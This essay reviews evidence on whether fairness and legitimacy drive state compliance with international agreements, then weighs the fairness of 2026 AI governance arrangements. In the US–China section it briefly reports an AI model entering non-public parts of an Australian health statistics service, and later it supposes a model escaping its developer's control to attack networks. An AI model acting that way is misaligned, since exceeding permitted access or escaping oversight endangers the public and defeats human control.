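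In *The Legitimacy of International Regimes* (2008), Helmut Breitmeier used a database of 23 environmental regimes to assess their legitimacy. He considered who took part in them and what they achieved, including whether their members complied. This is a sensible way to judge whether a regime deserves support, but it cannot test Franck's claim because it counts compliance as part of legitimacy.

### Fair talks and successful agreements

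Researchers have found clearer effects of fairness on outcomes other than compliance. *Procedures matter* (Albin and Druckman, 2014) examines 22 bilateral and multilateral trade negotiations. It compares how far each negotiation followed principles of procedural and distributive fairness with how effective the resulting agreement was.

Procedural fairness was very strongly correlated with effectiveness, and significantly more so than distributive fairness. Distributive fairness, meaning a fair division of the gains, made a difference in these talks only when the negotiators had also followed principles of fair procedure. Franck, by contrast, expected the two kinds of fairness to conflict.

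Friendly negotiations are easier to run fairly, which weakens this evidence. Two governments that want compatible things have little reason to hide documents or exclude each other from meetings, and they would probably have reached a good agreement anyway. When a few large economies want something that everyone else opposes, they have more reason to settle it in private. The original conflict may then cause both the bad procedure and the bad result, and 22 cases are too few to rule this out.

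Effectiveness here also describes the negotiation and the agreement it produces, rather than whether the treaty solves the problem it was made for. *Negotiating effectively*, Albin and Druckman's companion study of environmental talks, defines it by how many parties and issues the agreement covers, how comprehensive it is and how long it took to reach. An agreement could do well on all of these measures even if every party broke it the following year.

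Their earlier work on peace agreements comes closer to measuring compliance, because it examined whether the peace lasted. Agreements were more durable when their terms followed principles of equality. When peace lasts, the parties have usually kept at least the central promise of their agreement. But equal terms concern distributive fairness, so this result provides little evidence about whether the parties kept the peace because of how they had negotiated it.

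### Trusting another country's courts

Every year, in thousands of custody disputes, one parent takes a child to another country without the other's consent. Under a 1980 Hague convention, the country where the child ends up must promptly send the child home and leave the custody decision to the courts there. Efrat and Newman (2015), in *Deciding to Defer*, call this deference, meaning that one state accepts another's legal authority.

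The convention is useful to study because it has an unusual membership rule. When a new country joins, the convention applies between it and an existing member only if that member accepts it. This produces many decisions about the same treaty, with each government judging several countries and several governments judging the same country.

Efrat and Newman measured procedural fairness by the strength of the rule of law in each country. For the fairness of the custody rules themselves they used women's share of seats in parliament, on the assumption that countries with more women in politics treat mothers and fathers more equally. They then compared each newcomer with the country judging it. When the gap in the rule of law was one point wider, the likelihood of acceptance fell by 26 percent. A gap one percentage point wider in women's seats reduced it by 1 percent. If these effects compound,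 a difference of three points in the rule of law would cut the likelihood by about 59 percent, and it would take a difference of some 30 percentage points in women's seats to match a single point in the rule of law. (These figures come from a draft. The published article, *Deciding to Defer* (2016), makes the same argument.)

This design meets more of the requirements for a good test than most designs do. The measures of fairness come from outside the treaty and vary widely, and every government faces the same choice. But the measures describe how a country's institutions work, and nobody asked the governments what they thought of those institutions.

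Self-interest could also explain the results. Acceptance creates duties on both sides, so a government may refuse a newcomer because it doubts that weak courts there would send children back, and it does not want duties that the other side would fail to fulfil. Efrat and Newman also partly explain the decision by self-interest, since a government that sends a child to a biased court may suffer politically at home. Unfair procedure still affects what states do. This effect is closer to the Kadi judgments than to Franck's compliance pull, because the government is protecting people from unfair treatment by someone else.

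The study also does not test whether countries comply with the treaty by returning abducted children once they have accepted each other under it. A researcher could check whether courts return fewer children to countries with weaker legal systems than to those with stronger ones, even though the treaty requires return to both.

### Organisations under public attack

Another approach is to study what follows an open loss of legitimacy. *Global Legitimacy Crises* (Sommerer, Agné and colleagues, 2022) uses media reports to track public challenges from a variety of actors to 32 international organisations between 1985 and 2020. Some of the organisations had a legitimacy crisis in those years and others did not, so the two groups can be compared.

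In close studies of the World Trade Organization and the UN's climate convention, Sommerer and colleagues found that legitimacy crises had both positive and negative effects, which were linked to each other and sometimes reached beyond the organisation. An organisation under attack may lose support, or it may reform, as the Security Council did after the first Kadi judgment.

The book measures an organisation's capacity to rule, which is its main limitation as evidence about compliance. Members could quietly ignore an organisation that kept this capacity, or go on obeying the old rules of one that had lost some of it. Newspapers also report more on organisations that do important things, so an organisation that nobody criticises may be widely accepted or may be too weak for anyone to bother with.

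### How many studies measure compliance?

| Study | Outcome measured | Did fairness or legitimacy help? |
|---|---|---|
| Börzel and colleagues | Compliance: EU infringements | Power and capacity explained the pattern best |
| Börzel | Compliance: EU infringements | No: more hostile publics went with fewer violations |
| Zürn and Joerges | Compliance: similar rules at several levels | Unclear: the levels differ in too many ways |
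| Breitmeier | Compliance, among other results of environmental regimes | Not tested separately |
| Albin and Druckman | Effectiveness of trade agreements | Yes, especially fair procedure |
| Efrat and Newman | Acceptance of new treaty partners | Yes, on indirect measures of fairness |
| Sommerer and colleagues | Organisations' capacity to rule | Mixed |

Only four of these seven works deal with compliance, and the first two rely on the same kind of EU record, so they are not independent. Only those two test legitimacy statistically against power and capacity. The studies that favour fairness are about reaching agreements and choosing partners. This could mean that fairness matters more when states decide whether to make a commitment than when they decide whether to keep it. It could equally be because negotiations and acceptances are easier to observe than a government's reasons for obeying.

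In 2024 Tokhi and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically studied whether legitimacy leads states to comply with international organisations. The EU research comes closer to such a study than they suggest, but it uses the public's opinion of membership as a proxy for the government's opinion of the procedure.

The EU would be a good place to fill the gap. Researchers could ask the officials who negotiate each directive how fairly the others treated them and how much it will cost their country to carry out. They would have to ask as soon as the EU adopts the directive, before anyone knows which states will comply. A few years later, they could count each state's infringements and compare states that expected similar costs but disagreed about how fair the procedure was. Because the same government would win some negotiations and lose others, they could also compare each government with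 itself across directives, which would control for lasting differences between countries such as Denmark and Italy.

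## Survey experiments on fairness and compliance

The EU's records show which governments broke the rules, but not what those governments would have done under a fairer procedure. Survey experiments approach that question by describing an organisation or policy to people, randomly varying a detail, and comparing their answers. Because researchers randomly assign who reads about the fair procedure, an easy negotiation or a generous rule cannot explain the difference in answers. But these studies measure only what people say, not whether states comply.

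The survey experiments also test different links in the argument: whether an organisation's design changes how much compliance people expect, whether it changes how legitimate they think the organisation is, and whether learning that a policy is illegal changes how many people support it.

### What officials expect states to do

Tokhi and colleagues tested the link between design and expected compliance. Between May and November 2021 they invited 12,000 permanent staff at 35 international organisations to take an online survey. Each official who reached the experiment read about a fictional organisation with enough money and staff to do its job. Four other features varied at random:

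- Either all members could take part in decisions, or a few powerful members dominated them.
- The organisation could impose economic sanctions on violators, or it could only name and shame them.
- It checked compliance with its own inspections and other sources, or it relied entirely on states' reports about themselves.
- It produced its knowledge with outside experts, or with its own staff alone.

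The officials then said how far they believed member states would comply. Of the 978 who answered, 58 percent expected states to comply or fully comply, 36 percent expected them to comply barely or not at all, and 6 percent didn't know. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −2 to 2, with "don't know" as zero.

| Change in the description | Effect on predicted compliance | Standard error |
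|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions instead of naming and shaming | 0.170 | 0.07 |
| Decisions open to all members instead of dominated by a few | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| Independent monitoring instead of self-reports alone | 0.076 | 0.06 |
| Outside experts as well as the organisation's own staff | 0.060 | 0.06 |

Only the effects of sanctions and open decisions are statistically significant, and both are small. Switching from "barely comply" (−1) to "comply" (1) is a two-point change on this scale, so open decision-making had about the same effect as seven officials in every hundred making that switch. Together, the four features explain less than 1 percent of the variation in the answers.

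The fairness result is also somewhat fragile. It relies on treating "don't know" as the middle of the scale, which is odd because an official who doesn't know is not predicting middling compliance. When Tokhi and colleagues dropped those answers and used the original four-point scale, the effect of fairness was 0.083, equivalent to about eight officials in a hundred moving up one step. The effect was no smaller in practical terms, but it was significant only at the 10 percent level. It was again significant at the usual 5 percent level after they adjusted for the officials' age, gender and education. The effect of sanctions was significant at the 5 percent level in every version.

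Tokhi and colleagues conclude that officials see sanctions and fair decisions as eliciting more compliance than stronger monitoring or outside expertise. Their estimates don't quite support that comparison. The 95 percent confidence interval for monitoring runs from about −0.04 to 0.19, which includes both zero and the estimate for fairness. The two estimates differ by 0.07, with a standard error of roughly 0.09. Monitoring may therefore matter as much as fairness, or it may have no effect.

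### What the predictions can support

Only 8.4 percent of the invited officials took part, which is normal for this population. In *Incentivizing Responses in International Organization Elite Surveys* (2024), about 8 percent of World Bank staff answered a survey without an incentive, and offering a chance to win an Amazon voucher reduced the rate to about 5 percent. A low response rate doesn't bias the comparison between officials who read different descriptions. But those who answered may care more about global governance than their colleagues and have more faith in inclusive procedures.

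Officials' predictions are worth taking seriously mainly because officials watch governments carry out or ignore decisions every day. That experience also seems to have influenced their answers. Although they all judged fictional organisations, almost 80 percent of staff at financial organisations expected members to comply or fully comply, while 45 percent of staff at security organisations expected them to comply barely or not at all. An official's field apparently mattered more than any feature in the description.

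The descriptions also left out what the rules required. An official could not tell whether members had to file an annual report or close an industry, so the experiment cannot test the claim by Downs and colleagues that penalties matter most when rules are demanding. The experiment also had no version without a penalty, so the 0.17 is only what economic sanctions add to public criticism, which is itself a punishment for a government that cares about its reputation.

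The fairness result is similarly ambiguous. If a few powerful members dominate an organisation, its rules probably suit them and burden everyone else more. An official might predict poor compliance for that reason alone, without thinking anybody would resent the procedure. Tokhi and colleagues treat fairness as an indirect measure of legitimacy and conclude that legitimacy leads to compliance. They present this as a challenge to the sociologist Renate Mayntz, who argued that it is easy to overestimate how much legitimacy matters. But they never asked the officials whether the organisation seemed legitimate, so Mayntz could accept the result and explain it by the members' interests.

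Fairness may matter more where penalties are weak, as the legitimacy theory suggests. In an earlier abstract for the project, *Why Do States Comply With International Institutions?*, Tokhi, Binder and Tuncer-Ebetürk planned to examine how the features interact, but the January 2024 draft reports only their separate effects. A sample of this size could detect only an interaction of about 0.27 or larger, nearly twice the effect of fairness. Settling the question would take several times as many officials.

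Compliance may also affect whether an organisation survives. For *The Effect of Institutional Design on IOs’ Ability to Deal with Challenges*, Verhaegen, Dijkstra and Sommerer asked 763 experts in August and September 2025 to compare pairs of fictional organisations facing gridlock, the withdrawal of members or a shortage of money. State compliance was a key factor in the experts' judgments of which organisation would survive and carry out its mandate. If the experts are right, an organisation that loses compliance may also become less able to restore it.

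### What makes an organisation seem legitimate

In Franck's theory, fair procedure affects conduct by first creating a belief in legitimacy. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested whether an organisation's design affects that belief, using a survey of about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Respondents read one sentence praising an organisation and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10, while a control group gave a rating without reading anything. Each person did this for the UN's work on military conflicts, the UN's work on climate change, and the IMF.

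The table gives the wording for military conflicts in shortened form, with the average effect across all three subjects.

| What respondents read | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| UN actions strengthen democracy in affected countries. | 0.53 |
| The UN responds on time. | 0.46 |
| The UN holds its meetings in public. | 0.43 |
| UN interventions benefit everyone equally. | 0.38 |
| UN actions are effective. | 0.37 |
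| All countries have an equal say in UN decisions. | 0.26 |

All six averages are statistically significant, so people seem to care about both how an organisation works and what it achieves. But an equal say, the closest match to what Franck and Tyler mean by fair procedure, had the smallest average effect, and the effect was not significant for any of the three subjects separately. Its ranking is uncertain, because its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.46 and includes four of the other five estimates.

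Some respondents may not have believed that all countries have an equal say on military conflicts, and those who knew that five countries can veto Security Council resolutions had good reason to doubt it. Americans who did believe it might have disliked the idea. The control group is another weakness, because hearing anything good about an organisation could raise confidence in it. Dellmuth and colleagues answer that general praise should then have had an effect for climate change too, where none of the sentences had a significant effect.

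Fairness seems to matter more in the officials' predictions than in these ratings, but the two experiments made different comparisons. Tokhi and colleagues compared open decisions with domination by a few powerful states, while Dellmuth and colleagues compared an equal say with no information. People usually react more strongly to bad news than to good, so part of the officials' response may be a reaction to domination rather than approval of openness.

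Two other experiments concern climate policy. In one, from 2019, Brilé Anderson, Thomas Bernauer and Aya Kachi studied whether pooling authority, where states give a common body some control over decisions, affects how legitimate global governance seems. According to Tokhi and colleagues, the result shows that an organisation's authority matters little in this field. That should reassure negotiators who fear that a stronger organisation will automatically seem less legitimate.

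Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked in 2013 which global climate agreements the public would support. *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance* (Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg, 2021) reports that they found higher support for agreements that cost less, shared the burden more fairly and included more substantial sanctions. The fairness here is distributive, and the result for sanctions suggests that people who want costs divided fairly also want some assurance that others will pay their share.

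### Does a country's own say matter?

Governments that want more votes in an international organisation often argue that it will lose legitimacy without reform. Tallberg and Verhaegen, in *The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers*, examined this claim using a survey of 722 influential people in six countries, conducted between October 2017 and August 2019. About half were politicians, party officials, civil servants and diplomats, and the rest worked in business, the media, research and civil society. Because the survey did not include an experiment, it can show whether a country's voice in an organisation is correlated with belief in that organisation's legitimacy, but not whether one causes the other.

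Voting power in the IMF can be compared directly with respondents' confidence in it. The last column shows their average rating of their own country's influence, from 0 (none) to 3 (a lot).

| Country | Share of IMF votes | Elites with confidence in the IMF | Perceived influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.52% | 63% | 2.48 |
| Germany | 5.32% | 56% | 1.70 |
| Russia | 2.59% | 45% | 0.93 |
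| Brazil | 2.22% | 63% | 1.18 |
| South Africa | 0.64% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Philippines | 0.44% | 44% | 0.92 |

Respondents had a fairly accurate idea of their country's power, though Russians rated theirs lower than its votes would suggest. Brazilian elites had as much confidence in the IMF as American ones, although Brazil has less than a seventh of the United States' votes. The link between power and confidence was even weaker for the Security Council. Russia and the United States both have a veto, but 73 percent of Russian respondents had confidence in the Council, compared with 55 percent of American respondents. The figure was also 55 percent in Germany, which has no permanent seat.

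Tallberg and Verhaegen think the International Criminal Court fits the voice theory well, because confidence was highest in Germany and Brazil, which are members, and low in Russia, which is not. The fit is weaker than they suggest, because only 31 percent of South African elites had confidence in the court, the lowest figure of the six countries. South Africa was also a member, though its government had announced plans to leave. Countries also choose whether to join the court, so elites' confidence in it may lead to membership rather than result from it.

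In all six countries, individuals who thought their country had more influence in the IMF, the UN climate convention or the Security Council did not have significantly more confidence in that institution, after adjusting for their other views. By contrast, people who were more satisfied with an institution's fairness had more confidence in it. For the IMF, each additional point of satisfaction roughly doubled the odds that a person had confidence in it.

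Eyal and Fu's charge of circularity applies to the fairness result. The interviewers asked about confidence before the other qualities, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The finding on influence is also imprecise. All three estimates were positive, but for the Security Council the data are compatible with anything from a slight negative effect to more than a doubling of the odds of confidence with each step up in influence. The safest conclusion is the one Tallberg and Verhaegen state at the outset, that there is limited support for a link between a state's voice and the legitimacy its elites perceive. They go further and suggest that governments demanding more votes in the name of legitimacy are mainly bargaining for concessions. That may be right, but the survey did not cover China or India, which have pressed for a greater say in these institutions.

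A larger version of the survey, with 860 respondents, included people who work in international organisations, multinational companies and other global bodies. Verhaegen and colleagues again found that a country's perceived influence was unrelated to legitimacy, while the perceived benefits to the country were related to legitimacy for all three institutions. Elites seem to care more about whether an institution is good for their country than about how much their country controls it.

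None of this contradicts the officials' predictions, because Tokhi and colleagues varied whether every member could take part, while Tallberg and Verhaegen measured how much power respondents thought their own country had. A Brazilian diplomat can want every country to be heard without trusting the IMF more each time Brazil gains votes. If legitimacy depends on a principle such as giving every country a hearing, extra votes for a few dissatisfied states may do little to increase it.

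### Does illegality reduce public support?

If voters dislike breaking international law, their government has another reason to comply, even when no other state will punish it. To test whether voters do dislike it, researchers tell a randomly chosen group of respondents that a policy would break international law, then ask all respondents about the policy. Chilton and Linos review these experiments in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* and find that American opinion typically moves toward the legal position by 4 to 20 percentage points.

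The table gives some of the American results from their review.

| Policy | What one group learned | Change in support, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Torturing prisoners for information | It would break US commitments. | About −6 |
| Solitary confinement | Treaties the US has signed prohibit it. | −4 |
| Drone strikes | They violate sovereignty or cause excessive civilian deaths. | −6 to −8 |
| Restricting imports | It would break trade agreements and lead to a legal case. | −10 |
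| Trade sanctions on a foreign polluter | The polluter had violated a treaty. | +14 |
| Humanitarian military intervention | The United Nations had approved it. | About +20 |

Of these studies, the solitary confinement study isolates the cause of the change most carefully. It compared people who read about the treaties with people who read about human rights in general, so the 4 points measure what a treaty adds to a moral appeal. Other treatments mix legality with its consequences. People who turn against an import restriction after hearing that it will lead to a case at the World Trade Organization may do so out of respect for trade law or to avoid losing the case.

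An experiment on wartime conduct suggests the same mixture of motives. Arguments based on the law of war moved opinion by 12 points. Adding that the other side had promised to follow the law raised the total to 16, so some respondents were apparently thinking about what the enemy would do in return. A moral argument made no further difference.

Shifts of this size can matter politically because support for the policies in these studies often starts between 40 and 60 percent. A policy with 53 percent support loses its majority if support falls by six points. A rise from 20 to 30 percent would probably change nothing, and Chilton and Linos note that even a majority may not sway a government if few people base their vote on the issue.

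The experiments may also understate the effect of well-known rules, though not of obscure ones. Many people already know that torture is illegal, so telling them again cannot change their minds. One study found that telling people about the law reduced support for torture among civilians but not among military veterans, perhaps because the veterans had already heard about it in training.

Results from other countries vary more. Indians and Australians responded much as Americans did, but researchers have reported a backlash in some countries where international law is highly politicised. Chilton and Linos describe international law as highly politicised in Israel and Turkey. People who support the UN also tend to respond more strongly to legal information. Both patterns suggest that law persuades mainly those who accept its authority, as a theory of legitimacy would predict. But the experiments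 did not randomly assign these attitudes, and people who support the UN may differ from others in many ways, including how much they already disliked the policy.

The experiments therefore show that legality can influence support for a policy, but they give only indirect evidence that legitimacy does. To test this directly, researchers could describe the same rule to everyone, tell one group that all countries had helped write it and another that a few had imposed it, and ask both whether their government should obey it.

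### Excuses and support for punishment

Most of these studies give people one side of an argument, but in practice an accused government defends itself. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt 2025) examined how such defences affect support for punishing another country. In September 2024, about 2,800 Americans read about an unnamed government that may have invaded its neighbour, and about one that may have imprisoned and killed its opponents. In each case, the government either declined to comment or gave one of three defences.

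In the invasion case, the accused state could deny involvement and blame separatists, claim that the old limits on military force were obsolete, or claim that an emergency justified self-defence against countries harbouring terrorists. Respondents then said how far they supported condemnation, economic sanctions and other penalties.

When the accused government denied the accusation, support for punishing it fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mainly because people became less sure it was guilty. Claiming an emergency reduced support by about a third of a standard deviation, because people found the conduct less outrageous. Calling the law obsolete, which attacks the rule instead of claiming an exception to it, had no clear effect.

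Some respondents also read a reply from a UN expert body. A reply confirming the facts cancelled the effect of a denial, but a reply rejecting the claim of an emergency only partly restored support for punishment.

Morse and Pratt also tried to reduce the UN's legitimacy, so this experiment comes closest to testing whether belief in legitimacy leads to support. They told some respondents that critics had accused the UN of bias, undermining confidence in its judgments. The UN's replies were not significantly less persuasive to these respondents, although there was weak evidence of a reduction in the emergency case. A single sentence may be too little to change anyone's view of the UN, and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect, so the result is not good evidence that legitimacy doesn't help enforcement.

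A second survey covered staff of foreign and defence ministries in nine countries, including the United States, India, Nigeria and the Philippines. They responded to the defences much as the American public did, though there were signs of differences between richer and poorer countries. Surveying officials makes the results more relevant to governments, whose staff help decide how to respond to a violation.

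The success of the emergency excuse fits Franck's account of determinacy, which would predict that the excuse is less convincing when the exception has precise limits. Morse and Pratt did not vary the wording of the law, but their design could test this by giving some respondents a rule that defines "emergency" and others a rule that does not.

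## How fair current and proposed AI agreements are

International agreements on AI are too new to have much of a compliance record, but we can already see who wrote them, whom they bind and who had a say. The table covers the main ones as of December 2026.

| Agreement or forum | Who made it | Whom it binds | Who had a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Presidents Trump and Xi | The two governments, by political promise | The two governments |
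| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | Nobody | All 193 UN members |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and the other founding members | Its members | The founding members |
| Council of Europe convention | The Council's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states | States that ratify it | The negotiating states, with companies and campaign groups as observers |
| White House Accord | The Trump administration and AI companies | Companies, voluntarily | The administration and the companies |

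The two countries with the most advanced AI made the smallest of these arrangements. The forum where every country has a say does not bind any country.

### The US–China channel

In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim as a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations. Later that month the presidents met in Washington and announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

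The U.S. and Chinese governments each published their own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House promised another exchange "by November" and called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council promised one "in November" and called it AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name.

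The omissions in both texts matter more than these differences. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that no public statement had explained which incidents call for a warning, who would staff the channel, or what a government should do after an alert.

The Chinese side seems to have recognised the problem. The Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) cited a person close to the Chinese negotiators in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"). This person said that there had been very little time in September and that the specifics would have to wait for November. Yuyuan Tantian expected the two sides to discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report an incident.

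The presidents made promises in November but gave no public answers to those questions. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told an interviewer that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent added that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*,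 2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next", 2026) still listed the next session of the dialogue as due that month.

The arrangement is procedurally fair between the two governments. Both agreed to it and have the same role in it, and neither can outvote the other. China has more reason to complain about how the benefits are distributed, since the United States announced new limits on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

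A channel between Washington and Beijing does less for other countries. In June 2026 a model from OpenAI, an American company, entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were not open to the public, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. The channel gives Australia no right to a warning about such an incident. It gives Australia no duties either, so Australia's complaint would be that it bears some of the risk and has no say in how governments handle it, rather than that others imposed a rule on it.

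### The wider agreements

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's forty experts serve as individuals rather than government representatives, and no more than two can share a nationality. They summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without telling governments what to do. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and its co-chairs published a summary of the discussion. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) lists Barbados as the host of the panel's second in-person meeting in November 2026 and New York as the site of the second Dialogue in May 2027.

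This process is the most inclusive in the table and the least demanding. A country can attend every meeting without changing anything it does, and the panel's and the Dialogue's mandates exclude military AI. Downs and colleagues would call it an agreement with no depth. It is easy to make such an agreement fair because no country has to give anything up.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization has fewer members but is more ambitious. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai and commits it to "extensive consultation". AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten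 African countries and twelve Asian countries among the founders. The members include Pakistan and Indonesia but not the United States.

The organisation gives developing countries seats that they don't have in the US–China talks. But a seat doesn't guarantee a founding member influence, as the IMF's unequal votes show. The smaller founders' influence in Shanghai will depend on the organisation's voting rules, who pays for it and who chooses its staff.

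In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Members must make sure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, either by applying the treaty's principles to them directly or by taking other measures. The treaty exempts national security and excludes national defence.

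Signatories do not yet have to carry out the convention, which enters into force about three months after five of them, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and several Latin American countries joined the negotiations, but no African country did, and neither did China or India. States that did not take part, such as Kenya, can join later only if all the existing parties agree to invite them.

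The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, not an agreement between states. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for their internal controls due a month later. People all over the world use these companies' models, so the standards that the companies and the US government settle on will also affect countries that had no part in setting them.

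### What other governments asked for

*Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI when world leaders gathered at the UN in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The figures come from Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate.

Many governments wanted a say in the rules for AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that because AI will affect every state, every state should have a chance to shape the rules. South Africa's foreign minister asked for Africa to have a role in setting them, and Türkiye's president proposed a UN convention. The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had not adequately helped to create. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic also spoke at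 that session.

Others cared more about access to the technology. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable prices, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo backed a fund to help countries build their own capacity. South Korea proposed a global AI hub that would exclude no country from the basic benefits. These are demands for distributive fairness. Including these countries in negotiations would not meet those demands, because a government could attend every negotiation on safety testing and still be unable to afford the computers its universities need.

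Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, connected the two kinds of demand. He took seriously the calls to slow down, or "pace", the development of the most advanced AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If the leading countries agree to limit powerful models, they must also decide who may build or use them. A rule meant to prevent accidents could then give the countries that already have such models lasting control over everyone else's access. Dar did not say that the leading countries intend this, but the worry is reasonable even if they don't, because other countries may be unable to distinguish a safety rule from one that protects an early lead.

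These governments do not all want stricter rules made more democratically. Nigeria's vice president rejected what he called "paranoia" and stressed the uses of AI in health care, schools and farming. Argentina's president promised not to regulate in advance, and India defended each country's right to develop its own models in its own way. Some rich countries wanted more international control than the United States did. Finland and Norway launched an appeal for independent evaluation, testing before release, common standards and a study of whether to create an international institution. The Norwegian government said 22 leaders supported the appeal at the start.

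Some appeals to fairness are also bargaining. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both linked AI to their critical minerals, which the industry needs. Tallberg and Verhaegen suspected that governments demanding more votes in older institutions were also bargaining. But a government with bargaining power can still have a good argument, and Barbados made much the same case as South Africa without such minerals to offer.

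### The case for small forums

The United States and China justify negotiating without other countries partly by pointing to their lead in AI. When a Chinese spokesperson announced the dialogue in May, he called the two countries the "two leading AI powers" that need to work together, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said more bluntly that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

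One better argument for a small forum is speed. If a model escapes its developer's control and starts attacking computer networks in another country, a warning is useful within minutes or hours, and two governments can agree on a phone line much faster than 193 can. The presidents agreed in May to hold talks and announced the channel in September. The UN took almost a year after creating its Dialogue to hold the first meeting. The two governments have not settled the details quickly, though, since they still had no public threshold for a warning in mid-November.

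Secrecy is a stronger argument for limiting who receives incident reports. A useful report may have to explain how a model got past its safeguards, which a criminal group would like to know. The more governments receive it, the more likely it is to leak to the nonstate actors Bessent wanted to keep out. Even the United States and China may withhold information from each other. EconoTimes quotes Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, who thinks they could begin by exchanging limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

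But this is an argument for keeping the reports secret, and the rules about reporting can still be public. Governments can publish a definition of "serious incident" without revealing how any particular incident happened. They could invite every country to comment on the definition and still send the alerts to only a few.

The last argument is that very few actors have to comply. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most advanced models. If those companies accept a limit on training, it makes little immediate difference whether Barbados does. This argument holds for the most advanced models today but weakens as the technology spreads. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run or modify them. A rule about how people use such models would need the cooperation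 of many more governments, including some that had no say in writing it.

China supports both dialogue with the United States and AI governance through the UN. Its foreign ministry spokesperson was asked in September whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI and answered that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That position suits China, which can expect more sympathy than the United States from the UN's developing-country majority. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the Shenzhen gathering the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. For now, the countries that want a universal rule are asking for something that the United States, the leading AI power,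 has refused.

### A limit on perplexity

None of these instruments limits how capable an AI system may be. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), an article in The Next Web, describes a plan to do so that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026. AI companies would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

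Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Real models work with pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) If the words that actually appear had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a passage has two words, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

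This number is attractive as the basis for a rule because anyone with access to the model and an agreed test passage can calculate it, and companies can't dispute what a value of 4 means. Setting the same limit for everyone also partly addresses Pakistan's worry, because latecomers could catch up to the limit while the leaders waited. But the gatekeeping problem returns when somebody has to decide whose safeguards are good enough to go beyond the limit.

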